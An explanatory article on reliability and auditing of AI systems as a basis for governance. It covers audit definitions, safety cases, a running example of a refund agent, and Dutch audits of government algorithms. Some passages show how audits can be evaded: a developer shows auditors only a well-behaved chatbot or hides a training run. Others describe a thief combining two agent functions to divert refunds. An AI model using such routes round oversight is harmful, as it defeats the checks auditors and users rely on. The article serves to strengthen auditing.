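# Reliability and auditing of AI systems as a basis for AI governance

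## What reliability and auditing mean

An audit of an AI system is a structured examination of whether the system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated criteria. An auditor independent of the people responsible for the system carries it out and reports a conclusion to those deciding whether to use, buy, insure or permit the system. Auditing has long been practised in finance and industrial safety, and since the mid-2010s researchers, companies and legislators have applied it to AI. New York City, for example, bars employers from using an AI tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the previous year.

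Reliability is one of the main properties that an audit can establish. In ordinary speech, a reliable system is one that people can count on. Engineers use the word more strictly, and auditors need the stricter sense because they can only test claims that are specific enough to be shown false.

### Reliability

Reliability usually means the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. This definition comes from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology adopted it for AI in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its framework for managing AI risks. Engineers use nearly the same words for pumps and relays, as in the entry *reliability of an item* in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary.

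Each part of the definition requires a decision before testing can begin. "As required" presupposes a description of what the system should do, which for a pump may be a flow rate. For a system that answers customers' questions about refunds, someone has to write down which answers count as correct and when the system should decline to answer or hand the customer over to a person. Requirements are harder to specify for general-purpose AI systems, because users bring tasks that the developer never listed.

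"Without failure" needs a rule for what counts as a failure. A wrong refund amount, a late answer and an invented company policy might all count, but they do not matter equally, and the number of failures alone does not show how serious they were. NIST also notes that some types of AI failure cause greater harm than others, and that people may have to step in where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors.

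According to Electropedia, the time in a reliability claim can be calendar time, operating cycles or distance run, as long as the claim states the unit. An AI developer might count conversations, completed tasks or months in service. Time also matters for software because it changes while people use it. Developers adjust the model and the programs around it, and users change their habits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable systems, warns that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

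The last element is the conditions, which for a machine include its mode of operation, stress, environment and maintenance. For an AI system, they are the users, inputs, tools and environment that a claim about the system covers. The refund system may work well for customers who write full sentences in English and badly for those who paste in a photograph of a receipt. A claim that covers only the first group can still be true. NIST uses a separate term, robustness, for a system's ability to maintain its performance across a variety of circumstances, including uses that nobody anticipated.

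Reliability can also be expressed as a number. Electropedia's companion entry on reliability as a measure defines it as the probability of performing as required over a stated interval under given conditions.

People often confuse reliability with accuracy and validity. Accuracy is the closeness of a system's results to the true values, or to values accepted as true. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. Suppose that a hospital buys software to warn its staff which patients will deteriorate within a day. Its accuracy across 100 patients is 92%, but it is unreliable at night. It is right for 79 of the 80 daytime patients but only 13 of the 20 night-time patients, because night staff enter the vital signs late. Now suppose that the vendor repairs the fault and the software meets its specification day and night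 for a year. The hospital then discovers that the vendor designed it to predict which patients doctors would move to intensive care, a decision that depended partly on whether a bed was free. The software reliably does what its specification requires, but it is not valid for the hospital's purpose.

NIST treats validity and reliability together as a necessary condition for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as security, privacy and fairness. The condition is not sufficient, because a lending system could consistently meet its specification and still unfairly reject the same group of applicants.

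### The parts of an audit

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), describes an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the auditee meets the audit criteria. ISO wrote the guidelines for audits of management systems, which are the policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives, but allows their use for other audits if the auditors have the specific competence needed.

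An audit involves three parties. The auditor examines the system or practices of an organisation, called the auditee. The report users are the regulators, customers, insurers, investors or members of the public who rely on the auditor's conclusion. Accountants regard all three parties as essential. *The five elements*, guidance from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), excludes any engagement whose only intended user is the party responsible for the information. The report user may still belong to the same organisation as the responsible party. For example, when a company's board requests an audit of operations that its managers run, the board relies on the result and the managers are responsible for the operations. The auditee, a regulator or a customer may request the audit, and ISO calls whoever does so the audit client.

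The other parts are the subject, the criteria, the evidence and the conclusion. The criteria are the laws, standards, policies or claims against which the auditor judges the subject. For example, the refund system's operator claims that it makes no more than five wrong decisions per thousand requests from real customers in an ordinary month. The system is the subject and the claim is the criterion. The evidence could include conversation logs, records of past errors and the results of new tests. The auditor compares the evidence with each criterion to produce findings, then weighs all the findings in light of the audit's purpose to reach a conclusion. The level of assurance is how confident the auditor can be in that conclusion, and it depends on the work done and on the assumptions left untested.

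An auditor can check someone else's measurement or make a new one. AUASB's *Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2020), the Australian edition of an international framework for accountants, calls the first an attestation engagement and the second a direct engagement. In an attestation engagement, the measurement typically comes from the company, and the practitioner checks whether the resulting statement is free of material error. For the refund system, an auditor could check how the operator arrived at its error rate, or draw a fresh sample of requests and count the errors. Checking the operator's figure is likely to cost less, but it leaves the choice of measurement with the operator. An operator that counts only customer complaints will understate the error rate, and an auditor who only rechecks the addition will miss this.

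Brundage and colleagues use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. They use "evaluation" for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that operates it. An assessment involves evaluation, verification or both. An audit is an assessment with a systematic method, stated criteria or claims, evidence, and an examiner who is independent of the work being examined. Most assessments do not meet these requirements. A developer that runs a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on its own model has evaluated the model but not audited it, however good the benchmark is.

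In practice, people use these terms much more loosely. Bogen's *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* reports on a review of assessment efforts across industry, academia and government. People used "audit", "evaluation", "impact assessment" and "red teaming" (probing a system for weaknesses, often as an attacker would) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. Bogen's team found it more useful to place each effort on two scales. One is specificity, which runs from open-ended exploration for unknown harms to the measurement of a single precise fact. The other is independence, which runs from the developers' own staff to outsiders who have no contract with the company. New York's bias audit scores high on specificity and medium to high on independence. It produces results that people can compare across employers, but it is poorly suited to discovering discrimination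 that its metric does not capture. A company's internal red teaming before a release, by contrast, is broad and not independent.

These distinctions matter in practice because a legislature can require "an audit", or a company can announce one, and the work that follows may not serve the intended purpose. Under the definition used here, open-ended exploration is not an audit by itself, because it has no criteria to judge against. It can still be the best way to find out what the criteria should be, and an auditor may use it to gather evidence.

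*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as the capacity of an AI system, and of the processes that produce and maintain it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against set standards. The paper distinguishes auditability from transparency, which concerns what information is available about a system, and from explainability, which concerns whether people can understand how it reaches its decisions. Logs, traceable data and documentation can make a system auditable even when nobody can fully explain its individual outputs. Transparency and explainability still help because they give an auditor more information.

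### First-, second- and third-party audits

Auditors classify audits by the examiner's relation to the organisation. In a first-party or internal audit, an organisation examines itself or hires someone to do so. In a second-party audit, someone with an interest in the organisation examines it, typically a customer auditing its supplier. Independent auditing organisations, including certification bodies, conduct third-party audits, as do government agencies and regulators.

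An AI developer's internal audit department conducts a first-party audit when it examines how the company approved a new release. A bank that inspects the company whose model it licenses conducts a second-party audit, and a certification body that examines the same company conducts a third-party one. All three auditors might use the same documents and tests, but they answer to different parties, and so different people have reason to believe their results.

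Internal audits can also have a degree of independence. ERA's *Audit*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency that reproduces ISO's 2015 definition, includes a note that internal auditors can show independence by having no responsibility for the activity they audit. For example, a colleague from another department can audit a model's content filter, but not the engineer who built it. Outsiders tend to give internal audits less credit. Verma and colleagues attribute this partly to the variety of ways organisations conduct them, and partly to how rarely organisations share the results with anyone outside.

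Bogen points out, however, that people with no relationship to a company may lack the technical access they need to check its systems, or even to tell whether the data they receive are accurate. The term "third-party" also describes only an auditor's position. An outside firm may depend on the auditee for its fee, and it may have no better access to the system than an ordinary user does.

### Three older practices

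AI auditing borrows from three traditions, which differ in what they examine and in whether the examined party cooperates.

The word "audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and in Roman times it referred to the official examination of oral accounts. Through the Middle Ages, audits checked the honesty of people who handled money for others. Modern audits address the separation in large companies between the shareholders who own the business and the managers who run it. In 1844 the British Parliament passed the Joint Stock Companies Act, which required directors to give investors audited financial statements, and organisations that certified independent accountants soon followed. Cross-border investment, notably in American railways, spread the practice. In the 1980s auditors expanded their work beyond past transactions to include the processes companies use to manage risk.

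The most useful feature of financial auditing for AI is its division of labour. Managers prepare a statement about the company, and an independent professional examines both the statement and the internal controls meant to keep it accurate. Brundage and colleagues compare a system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's properties and risks, to the financial statement, and the developer's safety and security measures to the internal controls. Financial audits also show that outsiders can inspect highly confidential records and publish a conclusion without publishing the records. The problems of financial auditing apply to AI too. Enron's auditor had earned roughly as much from consulting for the energy company as from auditing it, and after Enron collapsed, the US Congress tightened the rules on auditors' independence. The public also tends to believe that a clean audit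 rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance, a mismatch accountants call the expectations gap.

Safety audits began in the factories of nineteenth-century Britain, where injury and death at work were common and workers organised to demand better conditions. A safety auditor checks whether a business follows its own policies and meets its legal duties. Auditors use a range of tools, including checklists, inspections and interviews with staff, because accidents have many kinds of causes. The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that most accidents in engineered systems come from flawed requirements or from the way people handle the system, rather than from broken components. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency blamed the 1986 Chernobyl disaster on flaws in the reactor's design and a long series of human errors and broken operating rules. Because inspecting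 hardware alone would miss such errors, safety auditors also examine how an organisation trains people, reports near misses and responds to warnings.

The history of safety auditing suggests what to expect from AI auditing. In the food industry, audits have reduced the number of incidents but have not eliminated them. A safety audit that becomes a box-ticking exercise can do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Safety auditors also often struggle to get the evidence they need because they depend on the auditee's cooperation, and AI auditors have the same problem.

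The third source is the "audit study", a term social scientists have used since the 1950s for a type of field experiment, often designed to detect discrimination. Researchers need no cooperation from the people or organizations they study. They send out applicants or applications that match in every respect but one and compare the responses. In a well-known 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés that had either white-sounding or black-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. Because the researchers assigned the names, they could rule out differences in qualifications and attribute the gap to the names. Employers did not have to open their files, and they could not improve their behavior for the experiment because they did not know about it.

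Researchers who conduct such studies often want to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction. A professional auditor hired by a company usually aims to reassure, which is one reason some scholars regard auditing as a ritual. People audit AI systems with either aim, and readers cannot tell which from the word "audit" alone.

### Narrow and broad audits of AI

The term "AI audit" has two senses, which come from these sources. In the narrow sense, an auditor sends a system many systematically varied inputs and infers from the outputs how the system behaves. This is the same method as the résumé experiment, with a computer in place of the employer. *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 article by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, did much to establish the approach. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru used it on commercial programs that classified faces by gender, and found them significantly more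 accurate for lighter-skinned men than for darker-skinned women. Other researchers have built virtual agents that imitate people using a search engine, to track how the results change over time.

In the broad sense, which comes more from finance and industrial safety, an auditor examines how an organisation builds and runs its systems. This includes where the training data came from, how staff tested the system before release, who could stop the release and how anyone would notice a fault afterwards. *Frontier AI Auditing* takes this broad view of auditing. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk arises from the interaction of software, computing hardware and company governance, so testing one component in isolation can lead an auditor to the wrong conclusion about the whole. They add that a model can cause harm without reaching the public, for instance if the company uses it internally or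 if someone steals it. Tests of the public product would not reveal either danger.

The two kinds of audit provide different evidence about reliability. An auditor can query the refund system to learn how often it fails on a sample of requests. The auditor can often do this without the operator's permission, which matters when the operator is unwilling to look for failures. The queries don't show why the system fails, and the results cover only the version tested. An auditor who examines the operator's processes may trace the errors to a gap in the training data, or find that nobody repeats the tests after an update. But an organisation can have orderly procedures and still run a system that gets refunds wrong. To support a claim about reliability over time, an auditor needs both measurements of the system's behaviour and some reason to expect that behaviour to last.

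### Why audits matter for governance

Developers know far more about their systems than the people who depend on them do. Publishing more would close only part of this gap. Some details are legitimately confidential because they would help a competitor or an attacker, and much of the rest means little to non-experts. A hospital or a town council also cannot realistically inspect every model it considers buying. An audit allows one qualified examiner to review the confidential material so that many outsiders can use the conclusion.

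Brundage and colleagues describe how careful developers in a market without auditing can spend money on safety and gain nothing from it, because careless developers make the same claims and buyers cannot tell them apart. If credible auditors make the difference visible, buyers can choose the better product, and careful developers begin to benefit from their spending. Some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether because they cannot judge the risk, and verified information about a developer's practices would give them a basis for setting a price. Regulators also need such information, since they cannot enforce a rule without some way to establish what a company actually does.

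Governing AI through audits therefore requires standards worth meeting, incentives to meet them, and evidence about who does. An audit supplies only the evidence. If a developer merely claims that it "thought about safety", an auditor can verify the claim, but the public will learn almost nothing. If an auditor finds that a system falls short of a demanding standard, the finding changes little until someone acts on it. A regulator may fine the developer or forbid the system's use, a customer may refuse to buy it, and an insurer may raise the premium or decline the risk. They all had these powers before the audit, but lacked the information to know when to use them.

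## How an audit differs from legal compliance, safety assurance and efficiency assurance

Auditing is a way of examining a system, and legality, safety, efficiency and reliability are properties that an auditor may look for. People who rely on audits want to know different things about the same system. A regulator wants to know whether it is legal, an insurer wants to know how much harm it might do, and a buyer wants to know whether it is worth its price.

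Suppose the refund system in the earlier examples is an AI agent run by an online clothes retailer. An agent is a program in which a language model can act through other software as well as answer questions. This one can read the retailer's order records and send instructions to its payment system. When a customer describes a problem in a chat window, the agent finds the order, compares the request with the retailer's written refund policy, and pays, refuses or hands the case to staff. It may pay up to €200 without approval, and it must hand over larger claims and any refusal the customer disputes. The retailer licenses the language model from a developer but wrote the policy and the agent's instructions itself. The retailer still claims that the agent makes no more than five wrong decisions per thousand requests.

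### Legal compliance

Legal compliance means meeting the law's requirements, while an audit only gives other people a reason to believe that a firm meets them. A firm can comply without an audit, as most firms do with most laws. If the agent pays customers what consumer law entitles them to and handles their data lawfully, the retailer complies even if nobody checks.

Auditors can also use criteria that no law contains. The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI) sets standards for the national audit offices that examine governments. Its *Fundamental Principles of Public-Sector Auditing* (2019) allows auditors to draw criteria from standards, sound principles and best practice as well as from laws and regulations. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to judge AI developers against their own stated safety policies and industry best practice, as well as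 applicable regulations. The retailer's claim about wrong decisions is one such criterion. No statute sets a limit of five in a thousand, so an agent that made eight wrong decisions in a thousand could fail its audit and still be legal.

An illegal system can also pass an audit. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, illustrates this with New York's bias audits of hiring tools, in which the auditor compares success rates by sex and ethnicity. Suppose a tool favours one group and the employer adjusts the scores until the rates look even. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids changing scores on the basis of sex or ethnicity, but an auditor who examined only the rates would find nothing wrong. To discover the violation, the auditor would have to ask how the employer arrived at the final scores, which the audit does not require.

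When a law requires proof of compliance before a product goes on sale, manufacturers usually provide it through conformity assessment, which is any procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. It may combine laboratory tests, inspections, a review of documents and an audit of the manufacturer's quality controls. Depending on the rules, either an outside body or the manufacturer carries it out. An assessment by the product's own designers is not an audit, but it may be enough to comply with the law. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires an outside body only for certain high-risk systems.

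Conformity assessment also determines only whether the requirements it covers are met. The retailer might hold a valid certificate that its payment software meets a security standard, but customers could not learn from it whether the refund policy is lawful.

### Safety assurance

Someone who checks compliance starts from a rule and looks for breaches, while safety engineers start from the losses people most want to avoid and work back to what could cause them. One influential safety method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), grew out of Nancy Leveson's work on accidents. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes its steps as moving from losses to hazards, then to unsafe control actions, and finally to the safety constraints that prevent those actions.

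For the refund agent, the analysis might start with the loss "a customer comes to physical harm". This could happen even at a clothes shop, because the agent can access delivery addresses. A hazard is a system state that can lead to a loss, and here the hazard is that a stranger learns where a customer lives. An unsafe control action is one that causes the hazard. For example, the agent might confirm the delivery address to anyone who types in an order number and a surname, including a violent former partner. The safety constraint is that the agent must never reveal an address, and engineers can enforce it by giving the model no access to addresses.

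Analysts look for four types of unsafe control action. A system can cause harm by omitting an action, by taking it at all, by taking it too early or too late, or by stopping it too soon or continuing it too long. Even with no broken part, the refund agent might fail to pay a customer who is owed money, pay a thief, pay before the returned coat arrives, or keep crediting an account after it has repaid the full price. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applied the method to AI tools that help engineers with safety analysis and identified hazards including an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed with unresolved errors.

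Once the analysis has produced a list of constraints, somebody still has to show that the system meets them and that the remaining risk is acceptable. In many industries, the developer or operator does this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the practice later spread to other fields, including health care and high-rise buildings (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Developers of frontier AI, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have included safety cases in their safety policies.

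A safety case needs an argument as well as evidence. The retailer might claim that its agent will not reveal customers' addresses, and argue that a model cannot reveal what it never receives. Its evidence would be the configuration of the order database and the results of tests in which people tried to get the agent to reveal addresses. Feakins and colleagues criticise one proposed framework for frontier AI because it offers test results for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without explaining why those results would establish the claim.

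Someone must also decide what "acceptably" means. Safety engineers identify hazards, assess and control the risks, set the level of risk they will accept, and keep monitoring. The retailer may tolerate some fraud as a cost of business but no disclosure of addresses. Engineers can estimate how likely each event is, but that estimate does not determine how much risk the retailer's customers should bear.

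Feakins and colleagues' main complaint about safety cases for frontier AI is that they concentrate on the moment of release. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the argument. AI developers, by contrast, tend to argue that a finished model is safe because they tested it and found no serious problem. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt similarly argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. This is a good defence of the method as other industries intend it, but a weaker defence of the AI safety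 cases they criticise.

A safety case is not an audit, because the people who write it are arguing for a conclusion. An auditor can audit a safety case, much as a financial auditor audits a company's accounts, by checking whether the evidence is genuine and whether it supports the argument. It is harder to check whether the analysts overlooked a hazard, because the document does not mention hazards that nobody thought of.

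### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

Suppose the retailer's specification requires the agent to confirm delivery details on request. An agent that gives addresses to strangers then follows the specification every time. It is reliable but unsafe, and no test based on that specification would record a failure. Reliable software can also become dangerous when engineers reuse it in a different system. The inertial reference software that tracked the Ariane 4 rocket's motion was safe in that launcher, but its record applied only to Ariane 4's operating conditions. When engineers reused the software in Ariane 5, it led to an explosion and the loss of the payload.

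Conversely, a system can be safe but unreliable. If a railway signal breaks down every week but always turns red when it does, it delays trains without causing collisions. The refund agent would be similar if it lost its connection to the order records several times a day and handed every request to staff until the connection returned. Customers would wait longer, and the retailer could not call the agent reliable, but the fault would put nobody in danger as long as the staff could cope.

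Some frameworks nevertheless count limited harm as part of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide the reliability of agents into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. By safety they mean only that failures have limited consequences, and they leave deliberate attacks out of their tests. They calculate the safety score as follows:

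safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of violations)

A violation is a breach of a constraint that the testers set beforehand, such as a ban on exposing personal data. Its severity counts as 0.25 if low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of its tasks and an agent that commits a high-severity one in 1% both score 0.99, because 0.04 × 0.25 and 0.01 × 1 both equal 0.01. Most operators would fear the second agent more. An auditor therefore needs to see frequency and severity separately, and the framework has a measure for each. Rabanser and colleagues see a similar danger in averaging safety with the other dimensions, since good results elsewhere could hide a rare catastrophe. They therefore leave safety out of the overall reliability score and treat it as a hard limit.

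*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) widens the definition of failure to include unacceptable ways of reaching a result, such as privacy breaches, unauthorised actions and unsafe use of tools. Under this definition, an agent that refunds the right amount but discloses an address in the process has failed. A reliability test can then cover more harms, but only those that someone has listed, so hazard analysis is still needed to identify them.

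A single failure can matter for several kinds of assessment. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. An engineer would record this as a wrong answer, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for it.

### Efficiency and performance audits

A system can be reliable, legal and safe and still waste money. Efficiency assurance gives people grounds to believe that a system produces good results for its cost. Public auditors have long experience of this question, because they examine how governments spend taxpayers' money. INTOSAI distinguishes three main types of public audit:

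- In a **financial audit**, the auditor determines whether an organisation's financial information follows the applicable reporting rules and is free from material misstatement.
- In a **compliance audit**, the auditor determines whether activities follow the rules that govern the organisation, which may include laws, budget resolutions, agreed terms and codes of conduct.
- In a **performance audit**, the auditor determines whether a programme or institution works economically, efficiently and effectively, and whether it could do better.

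Auditors may combine these types in one engagement. The retailer's accounts could show every refund correctly even if the agent paid the wrong customers, so a clean financial audit would not answer the questions that the other types of audit address.

INTOSAI's (2025) guidance on performance auditing defines economy as minimising the cost of resources while obtaining them on time and in the right quantity and quality. Efficiency means getting the most from the resources available, and effectiveness means achieving the intended results. For the refund agent, economy depends on what the retailer pays for the language model, efficiency on how many requests the agent settles for that money, and effectiveness on whether it solves customers' problems. If the agent closed conversations quickly by exhausting customers' patience, the cost per closed conversation would fall, but the same customers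 would telephone the next day with their problems unsolved.

A financial audit is always an attestation engagement, whereas performance auditors normally make their own measurements. They also look for the causes of poor results and recommend improvements. To audit the refund agent, they would need a basis for comparison, such as the cost and outcome of similar requests that human staff handle. If staff receive only the difficult cases, a simple comparison of average costs will make the agent look more efficient than it is.

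### The Dutch audit of nine algorithms

Public auditors have applied these traditions to algorithms, from simple fixed rules to machine learning. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit found that three of the nine met all its basic requirements. The court had developed these requirements in 2021, in consultation with government organisations, because the government had no common set. It selected the nine from algorithms in use across several policy areas, looking for those with a large effect on the public and a high risk of irresponsible use.

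In its news release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the court named the three algorithms that passed. One decided whether people were medically fit to drive, another matched traffic fines to number plates, and the third checked benefit payments. Many of the failures among the other six were ordinary management lapses. The police did not check their crime-forecasting system for bias. The National Office for Identity Data could not independently verify that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. That office and the migration directorate had both outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

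Two of the court's auditors, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, explain the method in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. The framework covers governance, privacy, the data and model, and general IT controls. Auditors use documents and interviews to rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then classify the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control means high risk unless the context or another safeguard justifies a lower rating. They use these ratings to decide whether the use of the algorithm meets the framework and, if it does not, whether to report a shortcoming to the minister.

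The court's audit mainly examined whether organisations had their algorithms under control. The criteria combined legal duties, such as those on privacy, with good management practice, so an algorithm could fail without breaking the law. It could also fail without having harmed anyone, because the court was rating risks.

The auditors considered what happens when an organisation stops using an algorithm. The Social Insurance Bank had stopped using one that assessed applications for personal budgets. Its staff then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An audit that considered only the dangers of using the algorithm would have missed these effects.

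### Four questions about the refund agent

An auditor could examine the retailer's agent for reliability, compliance, safety, efficiency or all four. The work would overlap, since the same conversation logs are useful for several of these purposes. But the auditor would judge the logs against different criteria for each purpose and report the findings to different people.

| Question | Criteria | Evidence | Person responsible at the retailer | Possible verdict |
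|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reliability:** does the agent perform as required, for the stated time and under the stated conditions? | The refund policy and the claim about wrong decisions | A fresh sample of requests, past errors, records of updates | Customer-service manager | The claim holds for typed requests, but nobody has tested photographs of receipts |
| **Legal compliance:** does the retailer's use of the agent meet the law? | Consumer, data-protection and payment law | The text of the policy, a sample of refusals, data records, legal analysis | Head of legal affairs | The policy breaches consumer law |
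| **Safety:** is the remaining risk of harm acceptable? | Constraints from the hazard analysis and the level of risk that the board accepts | The safety case, incident reports, attempts to obtain addresses or divert payments | Executive who approved the launch | Acceptable once the model can no longer read addresses |
| **Efficiency:** are the results good for the cost? | Cost and customer outcomes, compared with human staff | Invoices, staff hours, repeat contacts, customer surveys | Finance director | Good value for simple requests, poor value for disputed ones |

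The table's verdicts on reliability and compliance conflict. Suppose the retailer sells in the European Union, where online shoppers may withdraw from most purchases within 14 days, but its written policy allows only ten. A customer asks for a refund on the twelfth day, and the agent refuses. This decision is correct under the policy, and the agent makes it every time. Its reliability makes the breach worse, because an inconsistent agent would have refunded some of these customers. An auditor who defined a "wrong decision" as one that denies customers their legal rights would conclude from the same logs that the agent was unreliable.

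The fault lies in the policy, so the customer-service manager cannot fix it by improving the agent. Once the lawyers correct the policy, the retailer will pay more refunds, and the finance director may find that the agent saves less than expected. The earlier reliability results will also be partly out of date, so someone has to check that the agent now applies the 14-day limit, including to customers who ask on the twelfth day.

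iTrechter, a real system used by the Dutch police, had similarly mixed results. It searches data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for patterns that may indicate crime. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined it for *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV*, its annual audit of the justice ministry, published in May 2026. The auditors checked 48 risks in how a team that patrols the main roads used the system, and found that the police controlled most of them fully or partly. A public prosecutor must approve each search profile, no profile may run for more than a year, and officers may not use their powers on the basis of a match alone.

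The police had nevertheless failed to carry out a data-protection impact assessment, which the law required because iTrechter processes personal data on a large scale. The auditors acknowledged that the police were actively limiting the privacy risks despite this breach. They also found that the software was outdated and at risk of becoming unavailable. In the worst case, it could break down beyond repair. The police had been trying to replace it for five years.

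The court could not put a figure on efficiency. The police described applications like iTrechter as very valuable, but they did not track what happened to the matches from the profiles this team used. Nobody could establish how many matches officers had followed up, or how many of those had led to a result.

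## Deciding what to audit and against which criteria

Before testing anything, an auditor has to decide what to examine and what to judge it against. Either choice can determine the result. To find out whether the refund agent is reliable, an auditor could examine the agent, the language model inside it, or the companies that built them. Refusing a refund can follow the retailer's policy and still break consumer law.

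### Application, model or organisation

Early AI auditors mostly examined systems built for one purpose, such as recruitment or medical diagnosis. That approach did not fit large language models, because one company trains the model and many others adapt it for uses the developer cannot foresee. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes three layers of audit. Governance audits cover the company that develops the model, model audits cover the model before release, and application audits cover the products that other companies build on it.

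Some harms are visible only in the application. Whether a remark is offensive or a difference in treatment is unlawful depends on the setting and the country. An auditor who has only the model can find skewed training data but cannot tell whether a refund agent built on it discriminates against customers. In an application audit, the auditor first checks that the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the model's developer permits, then studies the product's effects on people before and after launch.

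A model audit is useful because many applications inherit the model's weaknesses. If a model confuses American and European dates, every retailer that builds on it may miscalculate return deadlines. Since nobody can test all future uses, Mökander and colleagues suggest either examining features that do not depend on how the model is used, such as gaps in the training data, or testing the model on many possible uses and combining the results. They propose auditing properties that bear on a known social or ethical risk, carry over predictably to applications, and can be measured with existing methods. Their examples are performance, robustness, truthfulness, and information security, by which they mean how hard it is to extract training data from the model.

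In a governance audit, the auditor reviews how the developer manages quality, assembles a dated record of its design choices, and maps who is responsible for what. Mökander and colleagues justify this layer by citing face-classification programs that worked badly for darker-skinned women. The vendors quickly improved the programs' accuracy once researchers had published the errors. They could evidently have done so earlier, which suggests that the errors came from poor risk management rather than a limit of the technology.

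The layers depend on each other. Application auditors use the weaknesses found in a model audit to decide where to look, and the developer uses records from the application to decide what to repair. The governance auditor checks whether the developer acts on those records. Mökander and colleagues argue that each company should take precautions at the stage it controls, and a retailer has no control over the training data. This is their reply to the objection that auditors should examine only applications, since that is where people come to harm.

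They would make governance and model audits mandatory for every company that develops and distributes large language models, and use application audits more selectively. They would not require governance audits of the companies that build applications, because there are too many such companies. An application audit of the refund agent could still catch the unlawful ten-day limit on returns, but nobody would examine how the retailer came to approve it.

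### Four errors of scope

Brundage and colleagues treat the whole company as the most important unit of analysis for frontier AI. They call judging the whole company from one part an "abstraction error" and describe four ways this can happen.

An auditor may examine only the most visible or best-behaved system. Developers run many systems at once, including test versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Suppose a developer invites an auditor to test its public chatbot, which refuses to help people break into computers. The developer's engineers use a version that lacks those refusals and can change files on the company's servers. A favourable finding about the chatbot would be accurate, but it would give a misleading picture of the company because the audit didn't cover the internal version.

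Configurations also change, and the same model can behave differently after someone edits its instructions, loosens a filter or connects a new tool. If an auditor tests the refund agent in March and the retailer raises the agent's payment limit from €200 to €1,000 in April, the March result no longer describes the system in use, even though the model is the same. A test on a trial copy has the same problem if the copy's settings differ from those of the live system.

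Parts that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose the retailer gives its agent two new functions. One lets customers change the email address on an order if they know the order number and surname, which looks harmless because it moves no money. The other pays refunds as vouchers, which looks safe because they go only to the email address on the order. But with both functions, a thief who finds a discarded delivery note can change the address and collect the voucher. Conversely, Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls can keep a model with worrying abilities low-risk.

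A company may secure its product well but its model badly. For example, it might protect its public service with passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, yet keep the model's weights on a poorly guarded server. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's filters. An auditor who tests only the public service would miss this weakness. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen.

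To avoid these errors, they want lead auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. If a developer cannot account for the computing power it has used, it may not fully understand its own activities or may be hiding a training run from the auditor.

### What a broad scope costs

Brundage and colleagues estimate what audits cost, though they describe their figures as highly uncertain. Auditing one frontier system for a few weeks to a few months might cost $300,000 to $600,000. A longer audit that also covers the company's wider practices might cost $1 million or more, and continuous access with specialised technical checks might cost several million dollars a year. A leading developer can afford these sums, but they could easily exceed what a retailer saves by using a refund agent. A broader audit also takes more of the audited company's staff time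 and exposes more of its secrets.

With a narrow scope, an auditor can study one question thoroughly, repeat the audit after an update and compare results across companies. A retailer that wants to know whether its agent can read photographs of receipts does not need an inspection of the developer's data centres. Brundage and colleagues accept audits of single components if the auditors explain how the component relates to the whole company. But they warn that a narrow scope can let a company meet its commitments in form but not in substance. They therefore want auditors to be free to widen the scope if they discover a problem.

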